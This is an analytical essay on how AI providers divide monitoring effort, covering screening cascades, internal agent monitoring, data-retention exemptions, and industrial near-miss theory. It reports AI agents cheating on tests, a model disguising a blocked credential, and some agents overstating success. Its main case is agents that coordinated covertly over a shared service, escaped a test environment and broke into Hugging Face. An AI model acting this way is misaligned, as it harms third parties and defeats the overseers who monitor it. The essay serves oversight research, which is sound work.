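Some insurers sell AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has backed companies' guarantees to customers about how well an AI system will perform. Armilla entered the market in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now offers up to $50 million in cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where an insurer had taken a public position on a threat, it offered cover 53% of the time. This figure is an upper bound because the researchers relied partly on marketing material. They found no product that covers simultaneous losses across many policyholders.

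The AI insurance products on sale do not closely match how often each problem occurs. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. Yet seven products cover drift, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may cause losses that nobody reports, so the comparison does not show that insurers have chosen badly.

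### Reasons for doubt

Some of the people who give these warnings would profit if others believed them. Armilla sells AI cover, and Erin Kenneally's new company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. Kenneally warned that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. Brokers, who earn money by arranging insurance, have reason to oppose exclusions because these leave them with less to sell. The chief executive of the broker Marsh said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

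No insured AI catastrophe of this kind seems to have occurred by late 2026 either. In June, Leung and colleagues still treated one as hypothetical. Zurich's report, based on interviews from July to September, used the CrowdStrike outage, which was not an AI failure, as its example of a shared dependency. But a few years without a catastrophe are weak reassurance, as they were for Florida's insurers before Hurricane Andrew.

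A better reason for doubt is that companies use the same model in different ways. They give it different instructions and permissions, and some require a person to approve its actions. Even small differences can matter. In Vaid's experiments, when one sentence in the instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 44% of agents working alone cheated before seeing anyone else do so. In teams that did not get this sentence and had not yet seen any work, 6% did. A flaw in a shared model might therefore harm only some of the companies that use it.

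Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether it is bad for everyone to use the same algorithm. They think the comparison to a field planted with one crop, which can fail completely, is too quick. They doubt, for instance, that a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people get rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. But agreement between models is only a danger where they are wrong, and some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so good judges would have rejected them too.

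### When volume makes the tail larger

In the invented example, one shared flaw in the company agents causes a $500 million loss about once in fifty years. Suppose the agents have 1,000 corporate customers, each with 10,000 runs a year, and the flaw costs each customer $500,000. If the customers' failures were independent instead, each customer would have its own 2% chance a year of losing $500,000.

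| Customers and type of failure | Expected loss a year | 200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, independent | $10 million | $16 million |
| 1,000, one shared flaw | $10 million | $500 million |
| 2,000, independent | $20 million | $28 million |
| 2,000, one shared flaw | $20 million | $1 billion |

When failures are independent, about 20 of the 1,000 companies have one in a typical year. More customers mean more small losses, but these average out. With a shared flaw, doubling the number of customers does not make a failure more likely, but it doubles the total loss when one happens, so rare disasters become more severe as usage grows.

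The stake per run is $1 in all four cases, so a provider that divided oversight by expected loss would treat a run the same way in each. The tail rule, with a cutoff of $100 million, would give the agents no oversight if their failures were independent, but half of all oversight if 1,000 customers shared the flaw. A provider therefore needs to know what its customers' systems share, as well as how much they are used, to tell whether a popular service belongs in the tail.

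Extra use can also make a flaw more likely to appear, for instance if each new task might trigger it. Volume then raises both the probability of a disaster and its size, and doubling both would quadruple the expected loss.

If the models' flaws were independent, dividing the 1,000 companies equally among five models would cut the 200-year loss from $500 million to $100 million. The expected loss would stay at $10 million because failures would be smaller but more frequent, with the chance of at least one in a year rising from 2% to almost 10%. The studies of correlated errors suggest the real benefit would be smaller.

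A shared flaw does have one advantage for an overseer. If a reviewer finds it in any one company's runs before it does damage, the provider can fix it for all 1,000 companies, whereas finding a flaw unique to one company protects only that company.

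## How do AI companies divide their monitoring?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about how they monitor their models, and both combine the volume rule with the tail rule. Most traffic gets an automatic check that uses few resources, so coverage roughly follows usage. The more resource-intensive checks and most expert attention go to a few subjects, such as biology, and to agents that could do severe damage.

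A screening cascade makes this mixture practical. It runs a check that uses little compute on everything, then a more compute-intensive check on whatever the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not screen for fraud or signs of suicidal thinking, which other safeguards have to catch. Anthropic therefore chose the subject by severity, then applied the first check to all traffic.

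### How the cascade became cheap

Anthropic's previous system used two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's response. Testers found ways to make the prompt and the response each look harmless on its own. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single one that judges the response together with the prompt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

Anthropic then built a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checked every exchange at about a third of the cost of the larger one. It passed about 10% of exchanges on to the larger classifier, a step Anthropic compares to passing a customer on to a manager. The smaller classifier could be oversensitive because it never refused anything itself.

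The cost of a two-stage cascade is

cost per exchange = cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of expensive check.

If the second-stage check uses 1 unit of compute each time it runs, the first-stage check uses 0.33 units on every exchange. The second stage runs on about 10% of exchanges, so it adds an average of 0.10 units, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. Sending nothing to the second stage would have saved only the other 23%, so the researchers needed a first stage that used less compute.

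The final version starts with a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces internal values called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. It averages the score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

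The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which cuts computation about eightfold, from 0.43 to about 0.055 units. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores from both. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, whose errors overlap more.

| Version | Compute, previous system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
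| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about one-fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, so some of the saving meant slightly worse service for users.

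Anthropic tested each version by having people look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight of a set of dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one such vulnerability. None of their strategies worked on all eight questions.

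These results are good evidence that the final version is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is safer than the two-stage cascade. Even if both had the same rate of vulnerabilities per query, testers would have found at most one in the final version almost half the time. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the testing programme did find strategies that worked against the two-stage cascade on all eight questions. A provider following the tail rule should worry most about determined experts like these.

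### How false alarms limit human review

Even a system that flags only 0.05% of traffic would produce 500,000 flags in a billion exchanges. If 100 of the billion exchanges are truly dangerous and the system catches them all, only one flag in 5,000 marks a dangerous exchange.

Reading every flag would take about 41,700 hours at five minutes each. The invented provider has 1,000 hours, enough to read 12,000 flags, which would include two or three of the 100 dangerous exchanges. Without the cascade, reviewers reading 12,000 exchanges at random would have about a 1 in 830 chance of finding one. The cascade makes an hour of review 2,000 times more productive, but reviewers would still miss about 98% of the dangerous exchanges.

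The system already catches every dangerous exchange, but the provider would have to cut the flag rate by a factor of about 42, to 0.0012%, for its reviewers to read every flag. A stricter threshold could do that but would probably miss some dangerous exchanges.

Automatic blocking avoids the shortage of reviewers because the system can refuse all 500,000 exchanges without anyone reading them, but users then bear the cost of false alarms. If each wrongful refusal costs a user $1, users lose about $5,000 for every dangerous exchange the provider stops. That is worthwhile if the exchange had a real chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster, but not if it would have caused $100 of harm. Providers can therefore justify much more sensitive classifiers for weapons than for everyday mistakes.

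An attacker can try again after one answer is blocked, so someone may need to investigate the account. A provider can make investigations easier by looking at a narrower group of users. If the invented research service had the same flag rate of 0.05%, its 100,000 runs a year would produce only 50 flags, and a reviewer could read them in about four hours. The real rate would probably be higher, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Even at a 5% flag rate, reviewers could read all 5,000 flags in about 420 hours.

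The provider can also group flags by account. If two people sent the 100 dangerous exchanges and 400,000 users caused the false alarms, those two accounts would have about 50 flags each, while most others would have one or two. Some working biologists would have many flags too, so a reviewer would still have to tell them apart from attackers. The provider must keep records long enough to notice the pattern, and some customers do not allow their records to be kept that long.

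### Biology monitors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes another cascade, which covers all traffic to a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. The first stage detects only whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model sorts it into one of three categories: content that would help someone make a weapon, content that could seriously help with either legitimate or harmful work, and general science. Both stages check user messages, information from outside tools and the final answer.

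This first stage selects by subject, whereas Anthropic's selects by signs of harm. Disguising a dangerous biology question as an innocent one is less likely to fool a subject filter, because the filter sends innocent biology questions to the second stage too. But this also sends a lot of harmless work to the expensive model, which is affordable only if the subject makes up a small share of traffic.

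OpenAI measured each stage's recall (the share of relevant items it caught) and precision (the share of its flags that were correct).

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | 96% | 74% |
| Is it dangerous? (hard test cases) | 84% | 65% |

Both stages have to flag a dangerous item for the cascade to catch it, so it would catch about 80% if their misses were independent. It would probably catch more in ordinary use, because the second test included examples that an earlier version had misclassified. Precision would probably be much lower than 65% if dangerous items were rarer in live traffic than in the test.

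The monitors back up the model's own training. On hard prompts written by testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model gave safe answers 88% of the time without help from the monitors. If the monitors caught 80% of the remaining 12%, 2.4% of the prompts would get unsafe answers past them. This again assumes that the model and the monitors fail independently. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing. The system relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

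The last layer is human review of suspicious accounts, which OpenAI does with help from experts on biological threats. It can ban these accounts and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that an attacker would need the product's help for weeks or months, so reviewers would have a chance to act even if one dangerous answer got through.

### Agents inside the companies

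AI companies also monitor the AI agents their own staff use. These agents do far less work than the public products, but they may have access to the code and computers that the companies use to build their next models.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time. The monitor received everything the agent had read, done and written in its reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Monitoring public traffic this thoroughly would cost far more.

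According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's system had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own plan.

A thousand alerts in five months is about 45 a week, close to the 50 or so cases a week that Anthropic's researchers read. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a company can set its thresholds to produce as many alerts as its staff can handle, so a low number of alerts doesn't necessarily mean that agents rarely misbehave.

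Anthropic relies more on sampling. According to rud.is, about half the text from Anthropic's agent frameworks passes through the deeper of its two monitors at some point. It also reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened on sampled traffic, where any particular run had a 0.2% chance of being checked.

Sampling works well for measuring common behaviour. If agents cheated in 1% of 10 million runs, a 0.2% sample would contain about 200 examples, but if they caused three serious incidents in the same runs, the sample would have only a 0.6% chance of including any of them. After the gaps in its monitoring came to light in July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to its internal cyber tests that can block an escape attempt before it happens.

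Google appears to have published no comparable figures for its own agents, although it gave METR confidential information about its monitoring.

### What an empty top category can show

Suppose OpenAI's "tens of millions" means 30 million runs. If the monitor detects every case of the most serious misbehaviour, finding none means we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10 million. If it detects only a tenth of cases, that limit rises to 1 in a million. If the agents can hide such behaviour completely, we can't infer anything about its rate from finding none.

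OpenAI's main published evidence for its monitor's sensitivity is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others they had not reported. But employees will mostly notice obvious misbehaviour, so this is an easy test. Planting attacks designed to escape notice is a harder one. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many reach a human reviewer after the second filter. If the monitor flagged 90% and the filter kept half, a reviewer would see only 45% of the attacks. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

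OpenAI also described its top category by the model's behaviour and motives, while the tail rule depends on the size of the loss. An agent that deletes a hospital's records because it is too eager to finish a task might not count as a schemer, even though the hospital loses as much as it would if the agent had been scheming.

Even perfect monitoring provides evidence only about the models it covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a new model, designed to work on its own for long periods, misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. When a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that evaluates the whole run, because individual steps could look acceptable. Similarly, Anthropic found that its pre-release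 audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in this year's cyber incidents.

OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying a small set of earlier failures. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged everything it missed to be minor. The monitor can also pause a run and ask the user whether to continue. Someone who already knows the task then clears false alarms, and the number of available reviewers grows with the number of users. But the user may be impatient to finish, or may be the person misusing the model.

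A record without disasters may also be too short to show that the risk is low. The invented provider would have about a 75% chance of completing 30 million research runs without a disaster, even though an expected loss of $100 per run adds up to $3 billion.

### Exempt traffic

Some traffic gets less monitoring for reasons unrelated to volume or severity. The 0.1% of coding traffic that OpenAI did not monitor came mostly from custom or local setups. At that rate, about 30,000 of every 30 million runs would go unmonitored. These runs are not a random sample, and an unusual setup may be more dangerous because it can bypass the usual controls as well as the monitor.

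According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

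Zero data retention agreements create a much larger exemption. Under these agreements, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Automatic checks still run on each request, but the provider cannot later compare requests or have staff read them. Many customers who want these agreements work in regulated industries such as banking and health care, where a failure could be very expensive.

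Checks on single requests can miss some attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Attackers may also steal a legitimate customer's credentials, and the provider may notice only because the account's behaviour changes.

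Anthropic first tried to remove the exemption for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, it kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The change affected only organisations with zero-retention agreements, because Anthropic already kept data from consumer accounts for safety purposes. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

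OpenAI took a different approach in August, when *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer can store the data itself, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account.

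In September, Anthropic offered a similar compromise. Automated monitors analyse conversations in storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's staff cannot read them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, and that eligible customers would get zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. For those customers, Anthropic had to go back to checking requests one at a time on some of its most capable models. Pogorelec reports that the system entered public beta in late November.

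The alerts go to the customer's security team and contain neither prompts nor answers, though the team can look these up in its own records. Review by the customer may work better, because a bank's staff know what normal work at the bank looks like and already have permission to read confidential files. But some customers will review alerts more thoroughly than others. A large bank may investigate an alert within minutes, while a smaller company may leave it unread. If one attacker targets 50 customers, each team may see only its own minor alert.

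## Do small, frequent failures warn of large ones?

A minor alert deserves attention if whatever caused it could also cause a disaster. If most AI disasters grow out of small failures that already happen every day, a provider that followed the volume rule would see many of those failures and could fix their causes, which would prevent some disasters without anyone having to predict them. But if disasters have different causes, the provider could eliminate every common failure and still face the same risk of disaster. Industrial safety engineers have argued for almost a century about whether small failures and disasters share causes.

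### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety manuals draw these numbers as a triangle, with the no-injury accidents at the bottom and the major injury at the top.

Many managers concluded that they could prevent major injuries by reducing minor accidents. If the ratio were fixed, a factory that cut its harmless accidents from 3,000 a year to 1,500 would also cut its major injuries from ten to five. This idea appeals to anyone with a small safety budget, because a trend can be visible within months among 3,000 accidents a year but may take years to detect among ten.

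The evidence for the ratio is weak. The safety consultant Fred Manuele later looked for Heinrich's records and could not find them, so nobody can check the count. The ratio also depends on which accidents count as "similar". A fall from a ladder may bruise one worker and kill the next, so it makes sense to put all such falls in one triangle. Paper cuts don't belong there, because preventing them would lower the total number of injuries without saving any lives.

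The relationship can even be negative. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, death rates tended to be higher in years with fewer reported accidents. One possible reason is that companies sometimes reduce reporting instead of accidents.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge gave a false reading, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system that opened to the air, and the vapour ignited near trailers where contractors were working.

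The refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, although three workers died there that year. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, strains and cuts. Precautions against these, such as wearing gloves and holding the handrail, don't stop a tower from overflowing.

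Other small failures at the refinery did warn of the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board found eight serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, flammable vapour gathered at or near ground level and could have exploded. It never ignited, so these six incidents did not raise the injury rate. Texas City is strong evidence against adding up all small failures, but it shows that a few of them can be very informative.

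### How a nuclear regulator scores near misses

Under a programme set up in 1979, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission score problems at reactors by how close they came to damaging the core, regardless of whether anyone got hurt. Given that a problem occurred, they calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

For example, suppose a reactor loses outside power. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If neither starts, the operators fail to restore power in time one time in 10. With invented figures like these,

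chance of core damage = 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 25,000.

If one generator is already out for repair, the chance is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. A power cut during the repair would therefore score 50 times higher, even if the other generator started normally and nothing else went wrong.

The commission calls an event a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if the score is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but the commission rated the event a significant precursor.

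The same plant had already had a precursor to America's worst reactor accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators closed off the leak in time. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was running at almost full power. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. Between the two events, engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

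### Near misses among the company agents

A similar score would help with the invented provider's company agents, which have 10 million runs a year, each with a 1 in 500 million chance of a disaster. Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in one run in 50,000. An automatic permission check stops 99% of these attempts, and a person who has to approve the action stops 99% of the rest. These illustrative figures give the same 0.02 disasters a year as before.

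| Events a year | Both checks working | Permission check stops only 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts that pass the permission check | 2 | 20 |
| Disasters | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The provider would wait 50 years on average for a disaster, but it could observe 200 attempts every year and look for their cause. To notice if the permission check weakened and the risk rose tenfold, it would also have to count the attempts that passed that check. Each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a disaster, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an attempt that has not yet reached either check.

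Monitoring ordinary traffic can therefore help protect against rare disasters, but allocating reviewers' time by volume isn't enough. Under the volume rule, reviewers would spend just under ten hours on the agents, enough to read about 120 runs. The chance that at least one of those runs includes a destructive attempt is only about 1 in 400. To find most of the 200 attempts, the provider would need to check every run automatically.

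Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An agent that disguises an action well enough to pass an automatic check may also fool the person approving it. The nuclear regulator can use long records to estimate how often generators fail. An AI provider would have to estimate how often its checks fail by planting attempts at harmful actions, and would still know little about how well the checks work against an agent that behaves in a new way.

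### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show what the models could do.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated by using a shared software package service as a message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about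 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. A few agents refused to take part, while others noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then carried on.

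OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe several earlier signs.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another during training | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
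| 27 June | Probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board |
| 8 July | Built a new message board | Testing had resumed the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert at OpenAI |
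| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The internal team made its observation more than six weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As with the memos before Three Mile Island, somebody had seen the problem, but the people who could have acted on it were unaware of it.

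The account of these early signs comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement excluded the earlier incidents and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The harm was limited. The agents took four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", which would make it a precursor to something larger too. The incident therefore shows that small failures can lead to a medium-sized one, but not how often a medium-sized failure leads to a catastrophe.

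### What a coverage figure leaves out

OpenAI reported in March that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. But on the July tests it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works. The March figure could still have been accurate, because it covered only coding agents. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring more on internal coding than on research.

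Even a figure that included every run could be misleading. Suppose the invented provider monitored all of its chat and company agents but none of its research service. Its coverage would depend on how it weighted the runs:

| Weighted by | Coverage without the research service |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 99.99% |
| Expected loss | 52% |
| Tail average, worst 0.5% of years | 17% |

A provider could truthfully advertise the first figure while leaving most of its tail unwatched.

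Unmonitored runs may also be more likely to go wrong. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and software it uses in its products. If 0.1% of runs lacked both monitoring and these protections, and were 100 times as likely to misbehave as the rest, they would produce about 9% of all misbehaviour.

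This is a good argument for reporting coverage separately for each kind of use, and for starting with the uses where a failure would do the most damage. It should not have been hard to guess that capable models needed close monitoring when they had fewer safeguards than usual and a task that involved hacking. A provider that followed the tail rule might well have given these tests top priority.

### The case for watching everything

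The earliest signs came from much less suspicious work. On 8 May, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed, so it tried to get around the restrictions on internet access and left a file in the shared service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a protein database it needed. A provider applying the tail rule would have had little reason to watch a spreadsheet task, but a cheap monitor running on every task could have caught these early attempts without anyone predicting where they would happen.

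In August, OpenAI estimated that its updated monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had used lessons from the incident to improve how well they detect this type of behaviour, so the monitors available in early July might have done worse. But the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a weaker monitor would have had plenty of evidence to find.

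Because so many agents took part, the provider could also have caught the activity by sampling. More than 50 agents joined the board within hours of the first message. If a monitor could recognise the behaviour whenever it saw it, the chance of catching at least one agent would depend on the share of runs it read:

| Share of runs monitored | Chance of including one of the first 50 agents | Chance of including one of all 1,200 |
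|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 91% |
| 5% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

A failure that spreads between agents, as cheating did in the swarm experiments, becomes easier to find as it grows. The provider still needs to find it early enough to stop it, and no amount of sampling elsewhere makes up for sampling none of the tests themselves.

An alert is only useful if people respond to it. On 27 June, staff investigated the security alert and traced it to agents using the message board, but let the test continue. They may have thought that suspicious network activity was normal in a hacking test. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have given staff better evidence, because it could tell whether an agent was attacking its assigned target or another company. They might still have made the same decision.

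Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. Even a low rate of false alarms could use up reviewers' time, as with the screening cascade. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have forced a decision in June, but it will be hard to keep if false alarms repeatedly interrupt valuable research.

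Monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), may also become less effective. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that the company's "ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI's newer Astra model can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. A monitor that would have worked in July could therefore miss similar behaviour in a later model, so providers also need to watch what agents do.

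The two lessons from the incident conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The company chooses which models to monitor based on how severe their failures could be, then tries to monitor all their tool use. This takes more resources than sampling, but nobody has to guess which task will go wrong.

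### Can outsiders check the coverage?

A company can easily overlook a gap in its own monitoring because the monitor produces no alerts there. The safety group Apollo Research proposes in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test six claims about their monitoring. The first two claims are that monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally, and that those monitors would detect agents running without permission.

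Before July, testing the first claim would probably have been more useful than testing the second. An evaluator who asked in June which internal uses had no chain-of-thought monitoring should have found the hacking tests, without having to predict an attack. The evaluator would need a complete list of uses and could not simply rely on the company for one. Since every run uses computing power, comparing computing records with monitoring logs might reveal uses missing from the company's list.

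Testing a finished model shortly before release would not have done this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it carries out such evaluations and offers a monitoring product, but the dates support it. The agents' behaviour began during training, and the main model involved was never meant for release.

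An outside estimate of monitoring coverage is lower than the 99.9% figure. METR estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures come from different times and count different traffic, so they don't show that coverage fell. But at the low end of METR's range, a quarter of these models' traffic would have been outside the system.

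Outside checks are still limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of internal agent monitoring, with public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports would be too slow to stop an attack that takes days, but they could reveal a gap in monitoring that had been open for months.

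### Which small failures count?

A small failure is a precursor if it has the same cause as a possible disaster and could have led to that disaster if one more safeguard had failed. The vapour clouds at Texas City meet this test, since only the lack of a spark prevented an explosion. So does an AI agent's attempt at a destructive action that is stopped only by the last check. A slip on the refinery stairs does not, because it could not have caused an explosion, whichever safeguard failed.

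For AI, the most useful collection of candidate warning signs is the catalogue METR published with its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overstepped their limits or deceived the people in charge of them. The incidents came from companies' public documents, private reports to METR and cheating on METR's own tests, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user wanted) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection).

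METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to. It knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios where agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern well. The agents were trying to pass tests, many of them impossible, and the common practice of cheating on hard tasks escalated into an attack on another company. This is good evidence that at least one kind of frequent failure shares a cause with much larger ones.

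The catalogue cannot show how often such failures happen, because METR did not draw the incidents from a known number of runs. Its scores also describe the agent's behaviour rather than how close the incident came to disaster. An agent that cheats blatantly in a sealed test may score high for overreach while several safeguards remain, whereas a less dramatic action by an agent with access to a company's main database may have only one left. A nuclear-style score would also record what else had to fail before somebody suffered a serious loss.

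Ordinary traffic gives a better idea of how often failures happen. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% included a severe case of overstating success. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The rates evidently depend heavily on who uses the agents and for what, so neither set of sessions gives a general rate.

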